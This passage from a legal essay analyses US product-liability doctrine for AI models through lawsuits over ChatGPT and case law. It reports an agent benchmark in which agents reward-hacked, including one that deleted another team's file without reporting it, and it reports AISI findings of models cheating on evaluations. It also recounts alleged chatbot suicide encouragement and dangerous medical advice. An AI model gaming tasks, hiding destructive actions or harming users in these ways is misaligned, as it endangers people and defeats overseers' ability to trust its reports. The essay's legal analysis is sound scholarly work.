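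But counting the total value of a model would make the test almost meaningless. A developer whose model helps a billion people write letters could use that benefit to excuse any number of poisonings. It could even improve its legal position by adding a recipe planner, though that would do nothing to prevent the employee's liver injury.

David Owen, an American torts scholar, proposed a better method in a 1997 article, which he called "micro-balancing". The jury compares the costs and benefits of the particular safety measure that the manufacturer left out, rather than judging the whole product. For a model, the jury would count lost benefits in every use, but only those that the safety measure would take away. The table saw's lost cuts count for this reason, but the assistant's letters do not if the measure is a program that checks doses against drug labels, because people could still use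 the assistant to write letters. The letters might count if the measure were retraining that made them worse.

This method requires an alternative design. Without one, the question is whether the product's benefits justify its risks. In *O'Brien v. Muskin* (1983), New Jersey's Supreme Court allowed a jury to consider whether an above-ground swimming pool with a slippery vinyl bottom was too dangerous to sell at all. A general-purpose AI system would nearly always pass that test, but a companion chatbot sold to children might not.

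### A filter and what it costs

The arithmetic behind the risk-utility test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a negligence case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L), or B < PL. Since few precautions prevent every accident, the useful comparison is between a precaution's burden and the amount by which it reduces the expected loss.

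Suppose an assistant has 100 million conversations a year and one in 10 million causes a loss of $5 million. The expected harm is ten such losses a year, or $50 million. A filter would cost $20 million a year to run. It would also wrongly block 500,000 conversations worth $20 each to users, which adds $10 million and brings the full cost to $30 million.

The filter breaks even if it prevents 60% of the harm. Preventing half would save $25 million, which is less than the filter costs, while preventing 80% would save $40 million. Two honest experts who disagree about whether it would catch five or eight of the ten cases would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the design is defective.

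The value of the blocked conversations matters almost as much. If each is worth $5 instead of $20, the filter costs $22.5 million and passes even if it prevents half the harm. But some of the wrongly blocked users may be people in trouble whom the assistant would have helped. If two of them each suffer a $5 million loss as a result, the benefit of the 80% filter falls by $10 million and it breaks even.

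The same figures show why counting a model's total value is a mistake. At $20 each, the 100 million conversations are worth $2 billion, forty times the expected harm. By that comparison, the developer would never have to add a filter, however cheap it was.

The calculation also favours small developers. A rival with a tenth of the conversations would face only $5 million in expected harm, so it could not justify paying the same $20 million to run its own filter. The same design might be defective when a large company sells it but acceptable when a small one does, unless the small company could rent a filter cheaply.

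A developer that does this calculation in writing risks punitive damages. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, partly because Ford had weighed lives and limbs against profits. The risk-utility test requires weighing costs and benefits, but jurors may be less forgiving if the company knew a cheap fix was available and put it off.

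### What the families allege about GPT-4o

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the California lawsuits over ChatGPT, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that GPT-4o was defective under both of the state's tests for design defects. Their son Adam was using the model before he died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. OpenAI disputes their account.

On consumer expectations, the Raines argue that nobody expects a chatbot to become a minor's confidant and then give him instructions and encouragement for suicide. They add that people expect safety features to keep working during normal use. On the day they sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The Raines also cite test results that OpenAI published in August 2025, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm measure for single questions but 73.5% for conversations of several turns.

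On risks and benefits, the Raines focus on changes to OpenAI's rules. They allege that from 2022 OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss suicide, and that OpenAI replaced this rule five days before it launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Under the new guidelines, the model was to encourage users to seek support and give them crisis resources, but it also "should not change or quit the conversation". The Raines allege that in February 2025 OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content but kept copyrighted material on it. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

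The old rule may have been narrower than the Raines suggest. The passage they reproduce required the model to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which is not clearly the same as refusing to talk to someone who feels suicidal. The allegation about the 377 messages may be more damaging. A developer can usually argue that dangerous conversations are hard to detect, but if the Raines are right, OpenAI had already built and paid for software that detected them.

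OpenAI replied in court that Adam's full chats show that ChatGPT did not cause his death and directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also cited his statements that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. Its lawyers claimed that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the warnings, The Decoder reports. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context.

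The hundred referrals could help either side, since they suggest both that the safeguards often worked and that the system repeatedly detected a crisis and continued the conversation. The claim of disguise, if true, would make any filter look less effective, but it is hard to reconcile with the flagged messages.

Other plaintiffs make similar claims about different harms. The family of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, also pleads both tests, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). They allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing him over to a human when no human was there. In *Brooks v. OpenAI* (2025), a man who survived a mental health crisis alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" (inclined to flatter and agree). Plaintiffs in *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) and *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) combine strict liability for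 the design with negligence, so they would still have a negligence claim if the judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product. By 1 December 2026, the San Francisco proceeding included 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

Charbel Habib's family has a harder design claim. His 15-year-old son Mathias discussed philosophy with ChatGPT, and Habib told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the chats led the boy to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. It is difficult to describe a safeguard that would have interrupted those conversations without also interrupting a student's questions about Aristotle. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a claim with a simpler possible fix. The parents of a woman with epilepsy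 allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, a request it could have declined.

### What would a safer model look like?

A design that is safer in one accident can be more dangerous in another. In *Dawson v. Chrysler* (1980), a police car slid off a wet road into a steel pole, which tore through its side. The injured officer argued for a rigid steel frame. Chrysler replied that crumpling protects people better in most crashes. The jury awarded about $2 million, and the appeals court upheld the award but worried that the next jury might find the rigid frame defective. The Restatement's comments address this problem by requiring courts to consider a product's overall safety, so an alternative design fails if it would introduce other dangers that are just as great.

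Plaintiffs could propose changing the training, but they would have to show which examples or grading methods would have produced safer answers, and that the developer could have used them at the time. An expert could fine-tune a copy of the model and measure the difference, but only if the court orders the developer to provide one. The side effects are hard to predict. A model trained to avoid stating doses might refuse to tell a nurse the correct dose, and one trained to agree less might disagree with a patient who is right.

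A separate filter is easier to prove because an expert can test it without retraining the model. The plaintiff has to show that the filter would have caught the conversation and how often it would block harmless ones. A dose check would probably have caught the employee's overdose, but it would also block some correct answers, since doctors sometimes prescribe above the labeled dose.

The Raines want ChatGPT to end conversations about suicide. They point out that OpenAI already used firm refusals for copyrighted material, which is good evidence that the technique was feasible. It is much weaker evidence that the technique would do more good than harm. If ChatGPT wrongly refuses to give someone a song lyric, they lose very little, but someone in despair may take a refusal as one more rejection or turn to a less careful chatbot. A plaintiff would need evidence about what happens to people after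 the conversation stops. The Raines also cite a milder alternative from a group of clinicians, who recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by stating that it isn't human and giving a crisis number.

A plaintiff who relies on the lack of age checks must prove that a check would have identified the user as a minor and that the developer would then have blocked them or given them a safer version. Age checks also take away some of adults' privacy and lock a few adults out by mistake. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it didn't expect teenage users, since Bernard and Hendrix note that it gave its app age ratings of 12+ and 13+. But age checks would not have helped most of the people in the early cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths described in the request for coordination, and only two of those who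 died were under 18.

An earlier version of the same system is often the best evidence of feasibility, because the developer has already sold it. The plaintiff still has to show that the earlier version would have handled the conversation better and was not worse in other ways. This comparison is easier to make in AI cases than in car cases if the developer has kept the old model, because an expert can give both versions the same messages hundreds of times and count the dangerous answers. The experiment is imperfect because a real user would have replied differently to different answers.

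Later versions of a model can also help a plaintiff. After the Raines sued, Futurism reported that OpenAI said its safeguards included moving sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI has since described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. Courts often exclude evidence of later improvements so that companies are not afraid to make them, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the Supreme Court of California refused to apply the state's version of that rule to strict liability. A plaintiff in California can therefore use a new safeguard to argue that the old design was defective, although the company may reply that nobody yet knew how to build it.

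### Do rivals' scores prove that a safer design was feasible?

Under the Restatement's comments, a plaintiff can also point to a competitor's product already on the market as a reasonable alternative, if it does much the same job at lower risk and comparable cost. Such comparisons are becoming easier to find for AI. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents engage in reward hacking on ordinary tasks, which means taking a shortcut that appears to meet the goal instead of doing the job properly.

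Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. This is very similar to overwriting a firm's invoices. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

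| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The top and bottom of the table differ by a factor of nearly eighty. A developer near the bottom could not easily argue that this much cheating is unavoidable in a modern agent. Google would have particular trouble making that argument, because a plaintiff could compare Gemini 3.8 Flash with the company's own Gemini 4 Neon.

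But the plaintiff must show that the safer design was available when the developer supplied the product. Gray Swan's reports on the two OpenAI models date from 17 November 2026, so their scores are poor evidence of what anyone could have built a year earlier. With a subscription, though, the developer can replace the model at any time, so a plaintiff could argue that the developer supplies the product afresh each day and should have switched once a safer model existed.

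The models also have to be comparable. Google sells its Flash models as a fast, cheap option, and a customer who paid less may have had to accept more errors. A rival that cheats less might also be worse in some other way. Gray Swan's other results show no sign of this for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was also better than Gemini 4 Neon at resisting attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons. But those results don't show whether Astra is as good at bookkeeping.

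Rankings can also change with the test. In July 2026 *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by AISI, a British government institute, reported that models had cheated in all of the institute's capability tests. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives the rates for five models on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's three models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and Anthropic's two in 7.8% and 9.1%. Anthropic did better on those tasks, but OpenAI leads in Gray Swan's table. The models AISI tested were older than Gray Swan's and the tasks were different, and a defendant's expert would stress such differences in any comparison.

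Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy as measurements but harder to use in court, where the other side is entitled to challenge the method. A judge could let the experts see the questions under a confidentiality order. The plaintiff must also connect a model's cheating on a test to the injury. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that such cheating is a warning about how the model will behave in more serious settings. That is plausible, but a jury would want evidence about the setting in which the plaintiff was hurt.

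In California, the scores might be enough to put pressure on a developer, because it has to justify its design once the plaintiff proves that the design caused the injury. In Texas, the plaintiff would have to explain what a rival developer did differently, and the rival is unlikely to disclose its training methods. A low rate of cheating would prove very little for or against the employee's claim. She needs an expert to ask her assistant and its competitors her question about painkillers several hundred times, using the versions on sale when she asked it.

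## Can a single bad output prove a defect?

The employee could avoid the argument over safer designs if a court treated the wrong dose as a manufacturing defect. She would have to prove that what she received departed from the developer's plan, but the developer's care in training and testing the model would be no defense. So far, plaintiffs in the chatbot cases have mostly relied on design. Drug & Device Law's *AI Enters the Exam Room* (2026), which considers what claims patients might bring over AI health tools, also starts with design. But the woman suing xAI over altered photographs also pleads a manufacturing defect.

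### What is one unit of a model?

Under section 2(a) of the 1998 Restatement, which CALI reproduces, a product has a manufacturing defect if it "departs from its intended design". New Jersey Courts' *Manufacturing Defect* (1998), a model jury instruction, has jurors compare the product as made with the maker's "design specifications or performance standards". If they find a difference, they must also decide whether it made the product unsafe. The Ohio Revised Code's *Product defective in manufacture or construction* also allows comparison with "otherwise identical units" made to the same specifications.

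These comparisons need a unit, which for toasters is the individual toaster. But every subscriber to the office assistant uses the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so nobody got a worse copy than anyone else. Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a model's malfunctions are probably not manufacturing defects, because courts generally understand those as flaws in one item and not in a whole product line. The federal district court in New Hampshire uses similar language about "one defective item in a product line".

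Something like a bad batch can still happen when a developer runs a model. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that a misconfiguration on some of its servers had made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The model's weights were fine, but some customers got answers from faulty equipment. If a fault like that caused the wrong dose, the employee would have a fairly conventional claim.

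Otherwise the employee would have to argue that each answer is a separate unit. A model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and software then picks one partly at random, a step called sampling. If the model gives the correct dose a probability of 99.9% and a toxic one 0.1%, about one in every 1,000 people who ask will get the toxic figure. The employee could compare her answer to the one cracked bottle in a crate, and in Ohio she could point to the 999 correct answers as the identical units.

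The developer would reply that it chose random sampling on purpose, so the design includes all the probabilities and the rare answer conforms to that design. *Harduvel v. General Dynamics* (1989) supports this reply. After an F-16 crash killed the pilot, his widow blamed chafed wiring. The federal appeals court distinguished a product built in an unintended way from one built as intended that produces unwanted results, and it treated the chafing as a design problem. A toxic answer from intact weights looks like the same sort of problem, unless the "intended design" is something other than the weights.

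### A specification that anyone can read

Developers write down how they intend their models to behave, and some publish it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, call that document "a detailed description of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior" and explain that it plays a crucial role in training. The reference to intentions would help a plaintiff, because the test for a manufacturing defect depends on what the maker intended.

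On this theory, the published document is the design and the weights are the developer's attempt to build it. If the developer intended a model that gives accurate medical information and avoids harming people, an answer containing a toxic dose departs from that design, however hard the developer tried.

The theory has some practical appeal. McCarter & English's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability* notes that nobody can feasibly check a model against its design specifications, as an engineer could check ordinary software, so people judge it by the accuracy of its output. Behaviour is therefore the obvious thing to compare, and the phrase "performance standards" in New Jersey and Ohio law gives courts some room to compare it.

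Another route is the Ohio Revised Code's *Product conforming to representation made by manufacturer*, which treats a product as defective if it does not match what its maker represented, even if the maker was not negligent. But Ohio limits this to representations of material fact, and its courts expect the plaintiff to have relied on them. Few people who ask a chatbot about painkillers have read its specification, so few could show that they relied on it.

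### Aims, tolerances and a tax on perfection

Developers can object that these documents state aims rather than tolerances. A drawing for a steel shaft gives a diameter and the largest permitted deviation, so an inspector can accept or reject each shaft. The Model Spec and the constitution mostly describe goals that the model has to balance. For example, a model asked about a dose has to weigh the helpfulness of stating it against the caution of sending the user to a pharmacist. Askell and colleagues also expect to revise the constitution as their understanding improves.

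This objection works against a claim based on a general aim such as accuracy, like the one about the wrong dose. It is weaker where the specification flatly prohibits something. Both companies, for instance, rule out serious help with biological weapons, and an answer that gave such help would depart from the specification on any reading.

Developers can also argue that errors at a known rate are part of the design. OpenAI has tested how well its models adhere to the Model Spec, and reported clear improvement but "significant room for growth". A bottler could make a similar argument, because it knows that a few bottles in every million will have flawed glass, yet courts still hold it liable when one explodes. But an expert can examine the broken bottle and find a flaw that the other bottles lack, while the employee's copy of the model has no corresponding flaw. The developer decided that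 the error rate was low enough to sell the model, and courts review that kind of decision as a question of design, often with the risk-utility test. The known rate therefore undermines the manufacturing claim, but the developer can still be liable for the design.

The most serious objection is that the theory would punish developers for publishing specifications, since a company that wrote nothing down would have nothing to depart from. Mark Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, describes a wider version of this problem in The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*. A car maker intends an airbag to inflate when its sensors detect certain physical triggers. If it does so and the passenger is still hurt, the airbag has not departed from its maker's intention. But developers often define an AI safety measure by its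 result, such as "filter harmful content". Every harmful answer that gets through then departs from what the developer intended, even if nobody could have prevented it. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax", because adding a safety measure creates strict liability for each of its failures.

Geistfeld would return to the 1965 Restatement and read it as a kind of warranty in tort, which privity and disclaimers do not limit. A court would ask whether the safety measure performed more dangerously than consumers expect, and consumers who have been adequately warned do not expect it to eliminate all risk. This removes the tax, but it makes liability depend heavily on the warning.

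A Lawfare commentary on the constitution suggests that publishing it may instead help Anthropic in court, because the company can argue that it trained Claude in the most responsible way available. That argument could work against a negligence claim, but not against a manufacturing-defect claim, in which care is no defence. It is probably fairer to use these documents as evidence about design and care, as the Raines already do with changes in OpenAI's rules.

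### The flour barrel and the airbag

The employee may not need to identify a particular defect. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man walking past. He could not find out how it happened, but the English court let the jury infer carelessness, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows. Lawyers call this inference *res ipsa loquitur*, or "the thing speaks for itself".

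The malfunction doctrine in section 3 of the 1998 Restatement applies similar reasoning to products. A jury may infer a defect if the incident was "of a kind that ordinarily occurs as a result of product defect" and was not solely the result of other causes. But an appeals court repeated in 2008 that "proof of mere injury furnishes no rational basis" for inferring a defect (New York Courts, 2008). In West Virginia, the plaintiff must also show that there was no abnormal use and no "reasonable secondary cause" (West Virginia Judiciary, 2023).

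The Third Circuit's *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (2026) shows how narrowly some courts read the doctrine. Millentine Coates was driving a 2002 Ford Explorer in the Virgin Islands when, by her account, its airbags went off for no reason and she crashed into a hillside. The car's crash computer recorded neither the crash nor the airbags going off. It held some old fault codes that her expert found suspicious but could not link to the accident. He proposed taking the computer apart, but nobody did.

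The federal appeals court ruled for Ford. It held that the doctrine is for plaintiffs whose product is lost or destroyed, and that a missing crash record does not count as a missing product when the computer is still available to examine. Other courts disagree about this. The judges added that Coates would have lost anyway, because the car was 14 years old and had had three owners and several repairs, so the fault could easily have developed after Ford sold it.

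An AI developer would rely on the first part of that ruling, because developers usually still have the model. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly. The employee could answer that the weights are little help when no expert can find a defect by reading them. But the court was unimpressed that Coates had left tests undone, and the obvious test for a chatbot is to ask it the question again, which the employee should do before she invokes the doctrine. Her argument for using the doctrine is much better if the developer has deleted the model.

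The second part of the ruling helps her. The Third Circuit was wary of the malfunction doctrine because a car leaves its maker's control, after which owners and mechanics can damage it. The office assistant has no previous owners or worn parts, and it was running on the developer's own servers, under the developer's control, when it gave the answer. In that respect her case is closer to the flour barrel case than Coates's was.

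### What else could explain the dose?

The employee would still have to show that a wrong dose is of a kind of error that ordinarily results from a defect. Airbags do not go off by themselves in sound cars, but chatbots that nobody regards as defective make factual mistakes every day, and the more common such mistakes are, the less a single one proves. She should therefore define the incident narrowly, as a confident statement of a toxic dose of a common medicine in reply to a plain question. If good assistants almost never make that mistake, a jury could reasonably infer that this one was defective.

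She would then have to show that a defect was the most likely cause, though she need not rule out every other cause with certainty. She might have typed the wrong medicine, confused milligrams with tablets, asked as part of a story, or pushed the assistant for a higher number. The assistant might have copied the figure from a web page or from a document that her employer had connected to it, although the Jeppesen chart cases suggest that repeating someone else's error is a weak excuse. The employer's system instructions could also have affected the answer.

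She must separately prove that the defect caused her injury, because the malfunction doctrine does not establish this. She may have taken more of the painkiller than the assistant told her to, or also taken a cold remedy that contained it. Blood tests and the hospital's notes would matter more to this question than evidence about the model.

For the rest, the best evidence is the developer's log. A screenshot shows the question and the answer, but the log may also show which version of the model replied, the hidden system instructions, earlier messages, any documents the assistant retrieved, the sampling settings and whether a filter flagged the answer. Some of these records may soon be deleted. OpenAI, for example, normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it. The employee's lawyer should write to the developer and the employer at once to ask them to preserve everything.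 In federal court, if a company then destroys electronic records to keep them from the employee, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company.

### A thousand reruns

An expert can send the same question to the same version of the model again, but one rerun proves almost nothing because sampling can produce a different answer each time. Turning off random sampling does not fully solve this, because tiny differences in a busy server's arithmetic can change a word, and then everything after it. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers.

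If the expert reruns the employee's question 1,000 times with the original instructions and earlier messages in place, and 600 answers give a toxic dose, nobody can plausibly blame what she typed. An error that common is in the model everybody uses, so she has excellent evidence of a design defect but a weak manufacturing claim. If only one answer is toxic, the answer she received looks more like the cracked bottle, and the developer will call it a rare error that occurs at a known rate.

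If none of the 1,000 answers is toxic, that does not show that the employee misread the screen or altered the screenshot, as the developer will suggest. Zero errors in 1,000 tries is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as about 0.3%. If the true rate is one in 100,000 and people ask the question 10 million times a year, about 100 of the answers will be toxic, yet a test of 1,000 reruns will miss the problem 99 times out of 100. The expert would need about 300,000 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one toxic answer. An authentic log is enough to prove what the assistant told the employee, but she needs the reruns to show why it gave that answer.

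The expert should also change the question slightly. If the toxic figure appears only when the prompt includes the employer's instructions, suspicion moves to the employer. If it appears only after a long conversation, the developer may have failed to test long conversations.

### Should developers pay for every serious error?

Many scholars would spare the employee most of this work. Gabison and Xian report that several want courts to treat AI failures under strict product liability because the systems are so opaque. The provider is also better placed than the user to prevent the accident. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld sets out the mainstream argument that if victims cannot realistically prove negligence or a defect, companies that sell AI should pay for the injuries it causes and insure against them. He objects that this framing biases the analysis towards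 strict liability.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, gives a different reason, which is that some failures come from behaviour nobody can yet predict or prevent, so a court in a negligence case could not name any precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite that risk can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court similarly held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also worries that general strict liability would make developers withhold useful abilities, since they would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit.

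The two sides are closer on clear malfunctions than they first appear. Ramakrishnan accepts that a person harmed by one should not have to search a developer's files to prove carelessness, and proposes a malfunction doctrine within negligence law. If a model did something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong for a human, or that clearly violated a legitimate expectation of safety, the case would go to the jury without further proof of carelessness. A judge could also make the developer prove that it took reasonable care. The doctrine would help plaintiffs who cannot find an expert, which is a real problem because so many people who understand these models have worked for the developers or depend on them for access. It would also apply whether or not the court considers the assistant a product.

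Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, is more willing to leave some losses uncompensated. He gives the example of a self-driving car that swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, where nobody can tell whether the cause was the code, the training data or several systems interacting. He writes that one option is to leave the law as it is, because it has never compensated everyone who is hurt in a car accident. That is true, but leaving a loss uncompensated is harder to accept when the company chose to sell a system whose errors it can't explain.

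Under truly strict liability, the employee could win with the log and her medical records. Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, the same evidence would probably get her case to a jury, since people expect an assistant not to recommend a poisonous dose. The developer might still persuade the jurors that it had tested the model properly.

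## What warning is enough for a system with no fixed use?

The employee with the liver damage can also argue that the developer failed to warn her. She doesn't have to prove that one copy of the model was flawed or that a safer design existed. Under section 2(c) of the 1998 Restatement, a well-made product is still defective if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe. Developers can hardly object to the expense, since a sentence on a screen costs almost nothing, so they argue about which dangers they had to mention and whether anyone would have heeded the warning.

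### Slingshots and pilot lights

A seller has to warn about risks that it knew or should have known about when it sold the product. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case, the Supreme Court of California let manufacturers defend themselves by showing that nobody could have known of the danger, given the science of the day. This defense brings strict liability for warnings close to negligence, although the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the seller acted unreasonably in failing to warn.

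A seller does not have to warn about an obvious danger. In *Bojorquez v. House of Toys* (1976), a California appeals court rejected a claim over a slingshot sold without a warning because people already knew slingshots were dangerous. An AI developer can likewise argue that it doesn't have to warn users that chatbots make mistakes, because everybody now knows they do.

That argument depends on describing the danger very broadly. In *Burch v. Amsterdam Corp* (1976), a man was laying floor tiles when vapour from the adhesive caught fire. The label warned him to keep the adhesive away from fire or flame, but the District of Columbia's highest court thought a jury could find the warning inadequate because it did not mention pilot lights. Similarly, people who know that chatbots get dates wrong may not expect one to talk them out of going to hospital.

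The duty to warn can continue after the sale. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), the company had learned that the power brakes on its new Buicks could fail. It told its dealers but not the owners, and Michigan's Supreme Court held that it should have warned the owners promptly. Section 10 of the 1998 Restatement limits this duty to substantial risks, and to cases where the seller can identify the people in danger and reach them with a warning they can act on. Not every state accepts the duty. Where it applies, a chatbot company would satisfy it more easily than a car maker, because it can show a message to everyone who logs in.

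A good warning does not excuse a design that the seller could reasonably have made safer. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic mounted a tyre on a rim half an inch too large, and it exploded. A label on the tyre warned against this mismatch, with a picture of a worker being thrown into the air. The Texas Supreme Court still upheld the finding of a design defect, because competitors already sold tyres with a safer edge. The employee could therefore keep her claim about the missing dose check even if the developer's warning had been perfect.

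### The pastor's recliner

The most direct test of these rules is the suit Scott Winters, the former Florida pastor, filed against OpenAI in San Francisco in July 2026. According to Winters's complaint, he asked ChatGPT in October 2024 why his thigh kept going numb, and it listed possible causes and told him to consult a healthcare provider. When he asked about a prostate test in February 2025, it interpreted the result without that advice and offered to help with a treatment plan. He alleges that the disclaimers disappeared as he used the system more.

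In June 2025, dizzy spells confined Winters to a recliner. ChatGPT attributed them to a nervous system disorder, praised him for keeping still and suggested that his condition would not be serious until he had eight to ten more episodes. On 13 July he mentioned tenderness in his groin, which ChatGPT described as "not something dangerous". Within hours he was in intensive care with clots in both lungs. His doctors thought that lack of movement had caused the clots, and that smaller ones might explain the earlier dizziness.

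Winters claims failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor", that its terms of service cover this, and that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs medical attention. The case has since joined the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, according to *AI in Health Care*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

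Hansen writes in *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License* that after one early conversation, ChatGPT never told Winters to seek a doctor's opinion. But according to the complaint, in June 2025 ChatGPT mentioned discussing his symptoms with a neurologist, and it later noted that some medicines could help "with a skilled provider". OpenAI will certainly quote those remarks. After the second remark, however, ChatGPT added that he could probably recover without medicine and was already doing 90% of what a specialist clinic would recommend.

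In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), the California Supreme Court held that a jury could find a drug company negligent for promoting a dangerous antibiotic so heavily that doctors disregarded its printed warnings. Winters could argue that ChatGPT's reassurance similarly weakened its occasional mentions of doctors.

### The line under the chat box and the clause in the terms

According to Winters, the only label on the product was the usual small notice that it can make mistakes. The notice is always visible, which is its main merit, but it is the same for someone who wants a limerick and someone with chest pain, and it doesn't mention any specific injury. As the forecasting newsletter scenarica argues, a real warning label identifies the harm and what to do instead. The newsletter also claims that no American court has ever accepted so vague a warning. That is hard to verify, but *Burch*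 suggests that a jury could reject this one.

The terms of service are more specific. OpenAI's spokesperson relied on a passage warning users not to treat ChatGPT as their sole source of medical guidance. Whatever its effect as a contractual disclaimer, the passage works as a warning only if it reaches people in time to change what they do, which is unlikely if they accepted the terms months earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* also points out that OpenAI invites people to upload their health records to ChatGPT Health, its product for medical questions, an invitation that is in tension with the warning.

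Winters emphasises a change OpenAI made to its usage policies on 29 October 2025, three months after he fell ill. He alleges that the policies had previously prohibited people only from giving others medical advice through ChatGPT, and that the new version also prohibited them from getting personalised medical advice without a licensed professional. OpenAI said at the time that this restriction was not new. Either way, the rule is an odd warning, because it prohibits users from asking for something that the product readily provides.

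A warning inside the conversation reaches the right person at the right moment, as the one about the numb thigh did. But the warning fails if the system later abandons it and gives instructions instead, because the user might reasonably conclude that the danger has passed. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, started using ChatGPT in 2023 and later began asking it about drugs. At first it refused and warned him of the consequences. Dataconomy's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT advice allegedly led to son’s overdose* (2026) reports his family's allegation that ChatGPT gave him specific guidance once OpenAI introduced GPT-4o. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that, on the day he died, it allegedly recommended mixing Xanax with kratom, a herbal drug.

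### Does a system card warn anyone?

A developer's system card describes a model's abilities and the results of its safety tests. In its card for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, OpenAI called for more research on "anthropomorphism and emotional overreliance" and on health and medical applications. Winters cites this as evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger.

The card can hardly count as a warning to him. Developers write these documents for researchers, regulators and business customers, and a man with dizzy spells has no reason to look for one. This passage also contained no instructions on what to do. The same is true of the blog post in spring 2025 where OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI withdrew the update, but a post on a company website is not much better as a warning than General Motors telling its dealers.

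The card's call for research shows that OpenAI had recognised a question about people relying too much on the system, which is close to what Winters alleges. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI knew the model would dismiss the symptoms of a blood clot. A plaintiff with better evidence of what OpenAI knew could also seek punitive damages, which courts have awarded against companies that knew of a danger and failed to warn of it (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*).

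Developers might respond by publishing less, but this would protect them less than they might hope, because the law also covers risks they should have known about, and a plaintiff can demand their internal test results in a lawsuit. Most injuries never lead to a lawsuit, however, so a cautious legal department may still prefer a card that discloses little. Courts could reduce that incentive by treating a card as evidence only of the particular risks it describes, and by giving the developer credit for turning a finding into a warning that users saw.

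### Do people take any notice?

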